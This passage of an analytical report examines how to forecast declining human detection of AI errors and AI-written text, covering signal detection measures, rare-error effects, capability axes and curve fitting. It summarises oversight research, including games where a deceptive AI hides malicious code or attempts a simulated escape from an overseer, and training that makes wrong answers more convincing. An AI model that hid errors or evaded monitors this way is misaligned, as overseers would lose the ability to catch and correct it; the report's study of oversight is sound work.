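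| Generation | Hit rate | Logistic line, no floor | Exponential decay towards 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| 2 | 58% | 59% | 55% |
| 3 | 44% | 45% | 42% |
| 4 | 33% | 32% | 34% |
| 5 | | 21% | 29% |
| 6 | | 14% | 26% |
| 7 | | 8% | 24% |

The logistic line passes closer to the four points. But with 100 flawed items per generation, each hit rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell which curve is right. The forecaster has to choose based on what they believe about the reviewers.

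At a detection rate of 24%, reviewers can barely tell flawed work from sound work. They would reject 20% of flawed items by guessing, and their sensitivity (d′) is about 0.12, down from 1.42 for the first generation. At 8%, with false alarms still at 20%, they reject sound work two and a half times as often as flawed work, and d′ is −0.54. This requires flawed work to look better than sound work, so a forecaster who uses the logistic line is predicting, perhaps unknowingly, that errors will start to make work more convincing soon after the fifth generation.

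Suppose 50 of 1,000 items from the seventh generation are flawed. If reviewers catch 24% of them, they reject 12 flawed items and 190 sound ones, so about 6% of what they reject is flawed, compared with 5% of all items. If they catch 8%, they reject 4 flawed items and 190 sound ones, so only 2% of what they reject is flawed. The organisation has lost its check in both cases, even though the first detection rate is three times the second.

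If the reviewers had to point to the flaw, a hit rate of 8% would just mean that they found few flaws. The 20% would be the rate at which they made unfounded complaints about sound work, and the hit rate could fall below it. The same four hit rates therefore support a forecast of 8% when reviewers must point to the flaw, but that forecast is doubtful in the other format.

### Studies of people checking AI work

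Several studies have measured how well people find errors in AI output, but fitting a trend requires the same measurement for a series of models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) cover the most models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from three families, all from 2020 to 2023 and including GPT-4, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. The early models often failed by dodging the question or giving a non-answer. Later models almost always answered, and more of their failures were plausible but wrong.

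They also had people, mostly non-experts, judge whether models' outputs were correct, incorrect or evasive, with an option for "unsure". They defined a question's difficulty as how often people expected an average person to fail it. People reliably caught the errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple. The models made more errors on harder questions, but people did not reject more of those answers. The study compares how model generations fail, but it breaks down people's results by difficulty rather than by generation, so it doesn't show how their detection changed from one generation to the next.

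McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used the pointing format in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. OpenAI's contractors reviewed ChatGPT-written code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Other contractors then scored whether each written review included the known bug. They also recorded nitpicks and reports of bugs that did not exist, which is how a study in this format can count wrong marks.

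Language models acting as reviewers caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shortness of the human reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with certain Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They compared reviewer models of different sizes but did not vary the model whose code people checked, so their results provide no evidence about a trend in human detection.

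The 2026 studies are about people overseeing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed them but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

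Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They had to fix the code as well as notice the problem, and guessing would almost never have worked. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-rated beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

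The choice of task mattered even more. Rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, even though the agent was the same throughout. That range includes all the hit rates in the invented example, which fell from 72% to 33%. A researcher who used different tasks for each model generation could easily mistake a change of tasks for a trend.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied an agent that searches the web to answer questions. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's final answers were correct, using one of three summaries of its work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of requirements for the answer, along with the agent's assumptions. The errors occurred naturally in runs with GPT-4o. For each summary, the hit rates and false-alarm rates below come from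 23 judgements of wrong answers and 12 of correct answers. The d′ values are calculated from these rates, with the usual adjustment for extreme rates.

| Summary | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 8% | 0.93 |
| Text with links | 52% | 17% | 0.92 |
| Checklist | 65% | 0% | 2.14 |

People caught more errors with the linked text than with the flowchart, but they also rejected more correct answers, and their sensitivity was the same. The checklist seems better on both counts, but this is only weak evidence because there were so few judgements and each summary had different questions. In a later experiment with 12 people, an interface developed from the checklist helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before.

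People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In an earlier part of the study, people asked the agent to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The hit rate for this error is therefore 50% if noticing it counts as a hit, and zero if the person must also correct the result.

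Neither agent study compares model generations. Dissanayake and colleagues vary the kind of failure, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues vary the display. A trend line from ChatGPT's code in 2024 to a coding agent's in 2026 would not isolate the effect of model generation, because the people, the tasks and the required response also differ. A usable series would need something like the range of models in Zhou and colleagues' study, with enough human judgements to estimate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each model.

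### Errors become rarer

Better models make fewer errors, so even in a well-designed series, reviewers who see a realistic sample of each model's work encounter flawed items less and less often. People miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare, a problem that authorship detection largely avoids. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. Wolfe and colleagues established the effect in a 2005 experiment. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in that experiment rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

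People seem to miss rare targets more often mainly because their criterion changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 1.80). Sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

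Reviewer A from the earlier example has a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a d′ of 1.68. If flawed reports become rare and the reviewer grows more reluctant to reject, the false-alarm rate might drop to 5%. With the same sensitivity, the hit rate would then be about 52%, so the reviewer would catch 28 fewer flaws in every hundred. The chance floor would also drop from 20% to 5%.

In the invented series, false alarms stayed constant at 20%, so the fall in hits from 72% to 33% was a loss of sensitivity. By the same arithmetic, if false alarms had fallen to about 3% over the four generations, sensitivity would have been the same at the end as at the start, and the whole decline in hits would have come from a shift in the criterion.

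Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If the reviewer in the example approved 35% of the reports without looking at them because their mind wandered, the hit rate would again be 52%, but the false-alarm rate would be 13% rather than 5%, and the measured d′ would fall to about 1.2. So the false-alarm rate also helps to show why reviewers are missing errors.

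It is unclear how far these results apply to checking AI work. Naito (2026) applies them to human review of AI output in *Flow-by-Flow*, but the paper is theoretical and reports no measurements. Searching an image is different from following an argument or testing a program. The criterion shifts that Caruso and colleagues collected were larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens in ordinary review. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which may indicate publication bias. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and count milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. Reviewers of nearly flawless work might similarly begin to reject it for trivial faults.

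Dissanayake and colleagues' study provides limited evidence about AI work. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come between the failure and the defect. This would fit the idea that people relax soon after encountering an error. However, the 11 tasks came from just six people, and participants overall resolved silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Also, two thirds of the tasks had a defect, so we can learn little from the experiment about work in which one item in a hundred is wrong.

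### The errors that remain are harder

The remaining errors also differ from those that have disappeared. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model makes 100 errors in a month, 60 of them obvious and 40 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, or 66 in all. The next model makes only 10 obvious errors but still makes 40 subtle ones. With the same skill, reviewers catch 9 of the obvious errors and 12 of the subtle ones, or 21 of 50. The hit rate has fallen from 66% to 42%.

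Reviewers now miss 29 errors instead of 34. The detection rate can therefore fall while the output gets safer, so forecasting harm requires estimating both how many errors the model will make and what share of them reviewers will catch.

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and that errors on easy ones persisted. A wrong answer to an easy question can still look right. The shift from evasive or meaningless output to plausible answers matters more for error detection, because nobody needs skill to notice that a model has not answered.

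Wen and colleagues removed part of this selection by calculating false approvals only for questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. A comparison across generations could do the same, but it would leave out every error that the better model no longer makes, and with several generations there may be few shared failures left.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers can deal with both problems by planting errors. They then know where each flaw is, decide how many items contain one, and can put the same flaws into every model's work. Natural errors are the ones reviewers will face, but researchers have to find them first, and how they find them affects the result.

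McAleese and colleagues used both natural and planted bugs. The natural bugs came from answers that a contractor had already scored low and in which the same contractor had pointed out a clear problem. People found these easier to catch than the planted ones, as expected, since a person had already caught each one. The set could not include bugs that everyone had missed. There were evidently many such mistakes, because OpenAI's model reviewers identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

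The planted bugs were made deliberately hard to find. The contractors who inserted them were asked to check that a model reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The planted bugs were also more severe on average than the natural ones. Their hit rate therefore reflects the instructions given to the contractors, and can be lower or higher than the rate for errors a model actually makes.

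To collect a less biased set of natural errors, researchers need a way to establish the truth that doesn't depend on the kind of review they are studying. Wen and colleagues' programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, far more than an evaluator would write in ten minutes. Where no tests exist, researchers can use several experts without a time limit, though this costs more and they too may miss the subtlest errors.

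If reviewers find the same planted errors equally often in every model generation's work but catch fewer and fewer natural ones, the models' own errors have become harder to see. If detection of the planted errors falls too, the cause lies in the reviewers, their readiness to reject, or more convincing surrounding work. A forecast about real oversight needs data on natural errors as well, because a series with only planted errors can miss the first kind of decline.

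If one item in a hundred is flawed, a researcher needs 10,000 reviews to observe 100 chances to catch an error. Making half the items flawed reduces this to 200, but reviewers will probably be more willing to reject items than they are at work. Since rarity mainly affects the criterion, the researcher can estimate sensitivity from this smaller experiment and the false-alarm rate from ordinary work, where sound items are plentiful. A d′ of 1.68 and a false-alarm rate of 5% at work imply the 52% hit rate calculated above. This method works only if rarity doesn't change sensitivity in the task being studied, which a small test with rare errors could check.

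Organisations can also plant errors in real work to keep reviewers alert, but the evidence from visual search is discouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one increased detection. That remedy, bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted errors may make reviewers more willing to reject work without making them better at seeing flaws. That can still be worthwhile if missing an error does much more harm than rechecking sound work.

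## Choosing the capability axis: compute, benchmark score, composite index or release date

A forecaster with detection scores for several models still has to decide how far apart to place the models on the horizontal axis. Two axes can put the models in the same order but space them differently. The spacing affects the forecast because the forecaster extends the fitted line past the last model.

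A good axis has a value for every model in the series and a way to estimate the value for the future model in the forecast. It has no upper limit that models will reach before the forecast ends. It is independent of the judges, because an axis built from people's opinions of AI output already contains part of what the forecaster wants to predict. It also needs a plausible link to the work people are judging, and no candidate meets all of these criteria.

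### Parameters and training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the GPT-3 models, a forecaster can use either compute or the number of parameters with almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues list both for four of these models. OpenAI trained each of the four on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the last column below shows compute divided by the product of parameters and tokens.

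| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 350M | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 6.1 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3B | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 6.1 |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7B | 1.20 × 10²² | 6.0 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175B | 3.14 × 10²³ | 6.0 |

Compute is proportional to parameters when the number of tokens is fixed. Parameters grow 500-fold and compute 490-fold from the smallest of these models to the largest.

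Either quantity belongs on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. On an ordinary scale, seven of the eight GPT-3 models in the news-article study would sit in the leftmost 8% of the graph, and the slope would depend almost entirely on the 175B model.

Parameter count is no longer a reliable guide to training compute once the series includes a second model family. Meta's LLaMA-7b has 6.7 billion parameters, like GPT-3 curie, but Meta used over three times the compute to train it. LLaMA-2-70b has fewer than half the parameters of GPT-3 davinci but took 2.6 times the compute, so the two axes rank that pair in opposite orders.

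Compute is the better of the two, but developers also learn to get more capability from the same amount of it over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This figure is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold one depending on the model family used. To convert the compute of a two-year-old model into today's equivalent, a forecaster would divide by 36 on the central estimate, but the right number could be anywhere from 1 to 2,500.

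Training compute also leaves out most of the effect of later training. Zhou and colleagues list the same compute for LLaMA-2-70b and its chat version, which puts both at the same point on the axis. But Meta trained the chat version further with human feedback. Such training tends to replace evasive non-answers with plausible wrong ones, so reviewers of the two versions face different problems. Wen and colleagues likewise found that false approvals rose by 24 points after a round of training that barely changed the model's capability.

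Many models cannot be plotted by compute because the figures are missing. Zhou and colleagues' list gives no parameter count, token count or compute for GPT-4, and developers have not published these figures for the leading closed models of 2026 either.

### A single benchmark

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions. Developers publish scores on well-known benchmarks even for closed models. The main drawback of using a benchmark score as the axis is that no model can score above 100%.

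Models can reach that limit quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two tests differed somewhat, which may account for part of the rise. In June 2026 the publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50.

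On this axis, most models from before mid-2025 would sit close to 0%, and the leading models from late 2026 onwards would sit close to 100%. If detection rates kept falling among the later models, their points would form a vertical drop at the right-hand edge. A forecaster would have to place the models of 2028 at the same spot as today's.

Taking the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches both ends of the scale and formally removes the limit. But this doesn't help much at 42 correct answers out of 43. One more correct answer would make the log-odds infinite, and one fewer would move the model back by about a tenth of the distance the best score covered in those 14 months.

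Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models approach the maximum score. A single benchmark can still be a good axis for a short series if all the models score in the middle of its range and its questions resemble the work that people are judging. For example, a programming test is obviously relevant to how hard it is to find bugs in a model's code, whereas FrontierMath scores are hardly related to whether readers can recognise an AI-written guidebook.

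### Composite indices

A *composite index* combines many benchmarks, so that harder ones take over as the older ones saturate. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. Fitting finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues, who developed the approach, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take.

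A benchmark's slope determines how long it remains useful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would go from 20% to 80% in less than a year on ARC-AGI and in about two and a half years on WeirdML.

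The index has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so a forecaster can study how the index grows over time without having assumed a trend in advance.

It also predicts at least one outside measure fairly well. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

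All ECI values are estimates, and those for older models are rough. In a table with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. A table from 2026 puts it at 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The values change because Epoch AI refits them all as new results arrive. Llama 3-70B rose from 119.1 to 122.6 between the same two tables, so a forecaster should take all the values from one edition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values by definition, and the other models' intervals describe the uncertainty in their distance from these two.

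The capability value has to match the exact model that people judged. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, released 12 days later, scores 143.6. That gap is about a year of progress at the frontier, so a study that names the model only as "GPT-5.5" could put its point far from the correct position on the axis.

A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. For error detection in a particular field, a narrower index may fit better, and Epoch AI publishes separate ones for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which makes them look more capable than they are.

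The link is weaker for authorship detection, because the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and weren't designed to measure how human a text seems. Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests allow a rough check. GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B both have an ECI of about 129, but when the models were given plain instructions, interrogators spotted GPT-4o 79% of the time and LLaMa 62% of the time. They spotted GPT-4.5, which is almost nine points higher on the index, 64% of the time. Three models are too few to dismiss the index, but the difference between the two models with equal scores was at least as large as any effect of capability. Telling GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona had a larger effect, lowering interrogators' accuracy by 37 points. A capability axis can't represent that effect, because the model stays the same.

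### Ratings from human votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, people read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes determine each model's Elo rating, using a system from chess in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. These ratings have no maximum, and they exist for many closed models.

Ratings based on human votes are partly circular as the capability axis for a detection trend. A voter who misses an error may prefer the answer that contains it, so a model whose errors are hard to see gets a higher rating. If a developer trains a model to sound more convincing without making it more accurate, its rating will rise and people will catch fewer of its errors. The graph will then show detection falling as capability rises, even though capability has not changed.

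In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Arena ratings to measure general capability. Some weaker models did not fit the expected pattern, and they suggest that the ratings may partly reflect how well a model suits human preferences.

The circularity matters less for estimating how detectable an existing model is. Its rating is already available and, because it reflects what people notice, might predict detection better than a benchmark score would. For a future model, the forecaster would first have to predict how much people will like its answers, which is nearly as hard as predicting detection directly.

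### Release date

Anyone can look up a model's release date, and it has no maximum and negligible measurement error. It is also the only axis whose future values don't have to be forecast. It may be the only practical choice for image generators like those that Högemann and colleagues tested, which have no ECI.

Release date is a reasonable stand-in for capability only among models that were the best available when they came out. Google's Gemma 4 31B came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 142.4, almost the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. A series that mixed leading models with small, cheap ones would zigzag on a date axis for reasons unrelated to human judges.

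Release date also mixes progress in the models with changes in the judges. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people still relied on length, which was a clue to GPT-4's answers but no longer worked for GPT-5's. As more people learn the signs of current AI text, detection rates could rise even if the models stayed the same.

The time between a model's release and the experiment matters for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues ran their language-model judges in November 2024 for GPT-4 and in September 2025 for GPT-5. If the human judges took part at around the same times, people had 20 months to get used to GPT-4's style and about one month for GPT-5's. Some of the fall in detection might then disappear as people read more of GPT-5's writing.

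A researcher can separate the effect of newer models from the effect of judges' learning by having people judge an old model's texts again. In an invented example, d′ against an old model is 1.4 in 2024. In 2026, new judges from the same population score 1.6 on the same texts and 0.9 on texts from a new model. The original series fell by 0.5, from 1.4 to 0.9, but judges improved by 0.2 in the meantime, so the change of model accounts for a drop of 0.7. A forecast then needs one assumption about the models and another about whether people will keep learning.

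### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on two axes

Zhao and colleagues' human results can be plotted against either release date or ECI, and for one of their two tasks the choice changes the forecast by a year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an ECI of 125.8, and GPT-5 in August 2025 with an ECI of 150.0.

When people had to find the AI text, d′ fell from 1.36 to 0.77 in 2.4 years, a drop of 0.246 a year. At this rate, d′ would reach zero after another 3.1 years, in September 2028.

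On the ECI axis, the same 0.59 drop in d′ took 24.2 points, or 0.0244 per point. At that rate, the remaining 0.77 takes another 31.6 points, so d′ reaches zero at an ECI of about 182. The frontier was 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. At 14 to 15 points a year, the frontier would reach 182 around September 2027.

| Task | d′, GPT-4 → GPT-5 | Zero on the date axis | Zero on the ECI axis | When the frontier reaches that ECI |
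|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the AI text | 1.36 → 0.77 | September 2028 | 182 | about September 2027 |
| Find the human text | 1.10 → 0.27 | May 2026 | 158 | March 2026 |

(Dividing every d′ by √2, to match the usual forced-choice scale, would not change where the lines reach zero.)

The first row differs between the axes because the index has grown faster in recent years. It rose by about 10 points a year on average between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line fitted to release date in effect assumes that this pace continues. But Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, partway through that period, and the models that set records after GPT-5 have kept up the faster pace. At that pace, the remaining 31.6 points take about two years instead of three.

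The choice of axis makes little difference for the "find the human text" task, because d′ was already close to zero for GPT-5. To reach zero, the line has to extend by only a third of the distance between the two models, so their spacing on the axis has little effect. In the other task, it has to extend by 1.3 times that distance.

The ECI forecast depends on a forecast of the index itself. If growth fell back to 10 points a year after September 2026, the frontier would reach 182 in early 2028. At 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI reports for models that don't reason step by step before answering, it would get there in early 2029. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models were about to appear.

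GPT-4's ECI score is also uncertain. At the two ends of the interval around 125.8, the "find the AI text" line reaches zero at an ECI of 173 or 196, or in early 2027 or autumn 2028. It isn't clear which version of GPT-4 the score should describe. Zhao and colleagues used the June 2023 version as a judge and describe the answers as coming from the same model generation. Epoch AI scores that version about four points lower than the March one. With the June version, d′ reaches zero around the start of 2028 on the ECI axis and in May 2028 on the date axis, so the gap between the forecasts shrinks from a year to about five months.

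Uncertainty in the detection scores affects the forecast more than the choice of capability axis does. If the true d′ against GPT-5 were at either end of its 95% interval, the forecast date for finding the AI text would move to March 2027 or January 2032.

Most importantly, a straight line fits any two points perfectly on every axis, so the fit gives no reason to prefer date or ECI, or to believe that the relationship is straight on either. These forecasts show how much the choice of axis matters, but they are too weak to use for planning.

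Testing a third model could begin to show which axis better predicts detection, especially if the model is newer than GPT-5 but less capable, as GPT-5.5 Instant is. For finding the AI text, the line fitted to release date predicts a d′ of 0.59 against GPT-5.5 Instant, and the line fitted to ECI predicts 0.93. A new frontier model would be less informative because it would be both newer and more capable, so both lines would predict a lower d′.

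The "find the human text" forecast can already be tested. Both lines reach a d′ of zero before the summer of 2026, so an experiment with that summer's leading models would show whether people's detection had fallen to chance. The ECI line falls to a d′ of about −0.3 at GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, which would mean people pick the wrong text more often than the right one.

### How error in the axis flattens the slope

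When a series has more than a few models, random error in their horizontal positions has a predictable effect. It makes the fitted line too shallow. If the errors are independent of the true values and of the detection scores, then on average

fitted slope = true slope × λ, where λ = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors).

The ratio λ is called the *reliability* of the axis. Models at the far right of the graph are there partly because their capability is overestimated, and models at the far left partly because theirs is underestimated. The slope shrinks because these errors spread the points more widely along the axis than the true values would, while the detection scores cover the same range. Random error in the detection scores makes the slope less certain but doesn't flatten it.

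Suppose the true capabilities of a set of models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5. The reliability is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, so the fitted slope is 20% too shallow. If d′ truly falls by 0.025 per point, the fitted line falls by only 0.020. If the average model in the set has an ECI of 140 and a d′ of 1.0, the true line reaches zero at an ECI of 180 and the fitted line at 190. With ECI rising 14 to 15 points a year, the forecast is about eight months too late, and an organisation that relied on it would trust its reviewers for too long.

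A forecaster can estimate the reliability from published intervals. A 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, so dividing its width by 3.3 and squaring the result gives the variance of the errors. Subtracting that variance from the variance of the published values leaves the variance of the true values.

Error in the capability scores flattens the slope more when the models' scores are close together. For GPT-4, o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, which range from 126 to 162 in Epoch AI's 2026 table, the reliability is about 0.99 and the flattening is negligible. For five leading models from April to July 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5), the reliability is only about 0.6, because their scores are within six points of each other and each has an interval four to six points wide. The 0.6 is probably too low, since some of the error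 shifts all five scores together and doesn't flatten the slope. But a study that compares only the current best models will still tend to find too weak a trend. Adding one or two much older models reduces the flattening more than adding another new one.

Dividing the fitted slope by the reliability corrects the flattening on average, but it also magnifies any other error in the slope. The correction covers only the estimation error that the intervals describe. If the index measures mathematical skill and detection depends on writing style, the irrelevant part of the index acts much like additional error that no published interval includes.

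### The gap between judge and model

Detection depends on the judge as well as the model, which suggests using the difference in their capabilities as the axis. Engels and colleagues did this for AI systems that oversee other AI systems. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to deceive it. In one, the overseer has to notice malicious behaviour that the opponent has hidden in a program. They rated each model in each role and related these ratings to the model's general rating.

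They then calculated how often oversight would succeed when the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's, even with the best number of intermediate overseers. The success rate varied widely by task, from 51.7% for a debate game to 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape.

These success rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. The odds can also change while the gap in general capability stays constant, because a point of general capability can help one side more than the other. It helped the overseers more in Mafia and the opponents more in the malicious-code game. Suppose each point adds one point to the opponent's rating in the game but only half a point to the overseer's, and the two start with equal ratings. If both then gain 100 points of general capability, the gap between them is unchanged,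 but the overseer's rating in the game is 50 points lower than the opponent's, and it wins 43% of the time instead of 50%. The gap is therefore enough as an axis on its own only if a point of general capability adds the same amount to both sides' ratings in the game.

In the malicious-code game, the opponent's rating rose with capability, mostly because stronger models more often wrote malicious code that worked. Their working code was no harder to detect than that of weaker models. A forecaster who looked only at win rates would mistake the increase in working malicious code for an improvement in hiding it.

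In authorship detection too, results can differ widely at the same capability gap. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 each compare human answers with answers from the same model as the judge. The gap between judge and writer was therefore zero in both cases, but GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4.

A more basic difficulty with human judges is that the ECI doesn't score people. If every model faces the same kind of judge, the capability gap between judge and model is a constant minus the model's capability, so plotting against the gap gives a mirror image of the graph against capability. The gap is worth measuring only when the judges differ, for example when a company trains its reviewers or gives them AI assistance.

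In that case a researcher can estimate skill from the task itself, with a formula like the one behind the ECI:

log-odds of catching a flaw = reviewer's skill − difficulty of the flaw.

Among Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, a difference of about 1.9 in log-odds. If the next generation's defects were harder by that amount, advanced programmers would do as badly as beginners do now. The 1.9 is very rough because both groups were so small. The formula also assumes that harder defects are harder by the same amount for beginners and experts, which is doubtful where experts know a specific sign to look for.

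### Which axis to use

| Situation | Axis | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| One model family with published figures | Training compute on a logarithmic scale, or parameters if the amount of training text is the same | Fit raw and chat versions separately |
| Leading models from several developers | ECI or another composite index | Use one edition and the exact model setting, and include some much older models |
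| Error detection in one field | An index for that field, or a benchmark on which all the models score in the middle of the range | Replace the benchmark before models reach its limit |
| Models without comparable scores, such as image generators | Release date | Have people judge all the models in the same months, and an old one again later |
| Reviewers who differ in skill or use AI assistance | The gap between reviewer and task difficulty, estimated from the reviews | Check that equal gaps give equal detection for weak and strong models |

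Ratings from human votes are a last resort for forecasting, but they may help place an existing model on the capability axis if it has no other score.

A forecaster who uses the ECI should also fit the series on release date. If the two forecasts agree, the choice of axis matters little. If they differ widely, the forecaster should check whether capability has been growing unevenly, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ECI forecast is then preferable if the link between capability and detection is plausible and the series has enough models to test it. With only two or three models, the forecaster has no basis for choosing and should report both dates.

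## Choosing the curve to fit

The last choice is the functional form, or type of curve. Psychologists who study perception have long fitted curves to detection data, such as how often people notice a faint pattern as its contrast increases. Their standard equation has separate terms for guessing and carelessness, and it works for detection trends with one change.

### The psychometric function

The equation, called the *psychometric function*, is

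ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x).

Here x is the strength of the signal, such as the contrast of a pattern, and ψ(x) is the share of correct (or "yes") answers. F is a curve, usually S-shaped, that rises from 0 to 1. The floor, γ, is the score people get when there is nothing to see. The *lapse rate*, λ, is the share of wrong answers that remains however obvious the signal is, because people blink or press the wrong key. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, treat F as describing perception, and γ and λ as by-products of guessing and lapsing that must still be estimated accurately.

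In a detection trend, x is the model's capability, and detection falls as x rises. Replacing F with 1 − F turns the curve round:

detection(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × [1 − F(x)].

For very weak models F is close to 0, so detection is 1 − λ, the ceiling. For very strong models F is close to 1, so detection is γ. A common choice for F is the logistic curve,

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α))),

where α is the capability at which detection is halfway between ceiling and floor, and β is the steepness. In a forced choice between two texts with a lapse rate of 4%, detection would start at 96%, pass 73% at α and level off at 50%.

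For yes-or-no tasks, researchers often set γ to zero by default. Lesmes and colleagues instead start the curve at the false-alarm rate, which is also the floor for accept-or-reject reviews.

Lapse rates are usually a few per cent in perception laboratories, but they could be much higher when people review AI work. A reviewer who approves 35% of reports without reading them has a lapse rate λ of at least 0.35, so their hit rate cannot exceed 65%, however obvious the flaws are.

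### A wrong ceiling

Wichmann and Hill show how much one careless answer can change the slope of a fitted curve. In their example, an observer does six blocks of about 50 forced-choice trials and gets the first 49 trials of the easiest block right. The curve fitted at that point has a slope of 1.045. On the last trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong, so the score for that block drops from 100% to 98%. The slope then falls to 0.560 if the researcher has fixed λ at zero, but is 1.062 if λ is free to vary.

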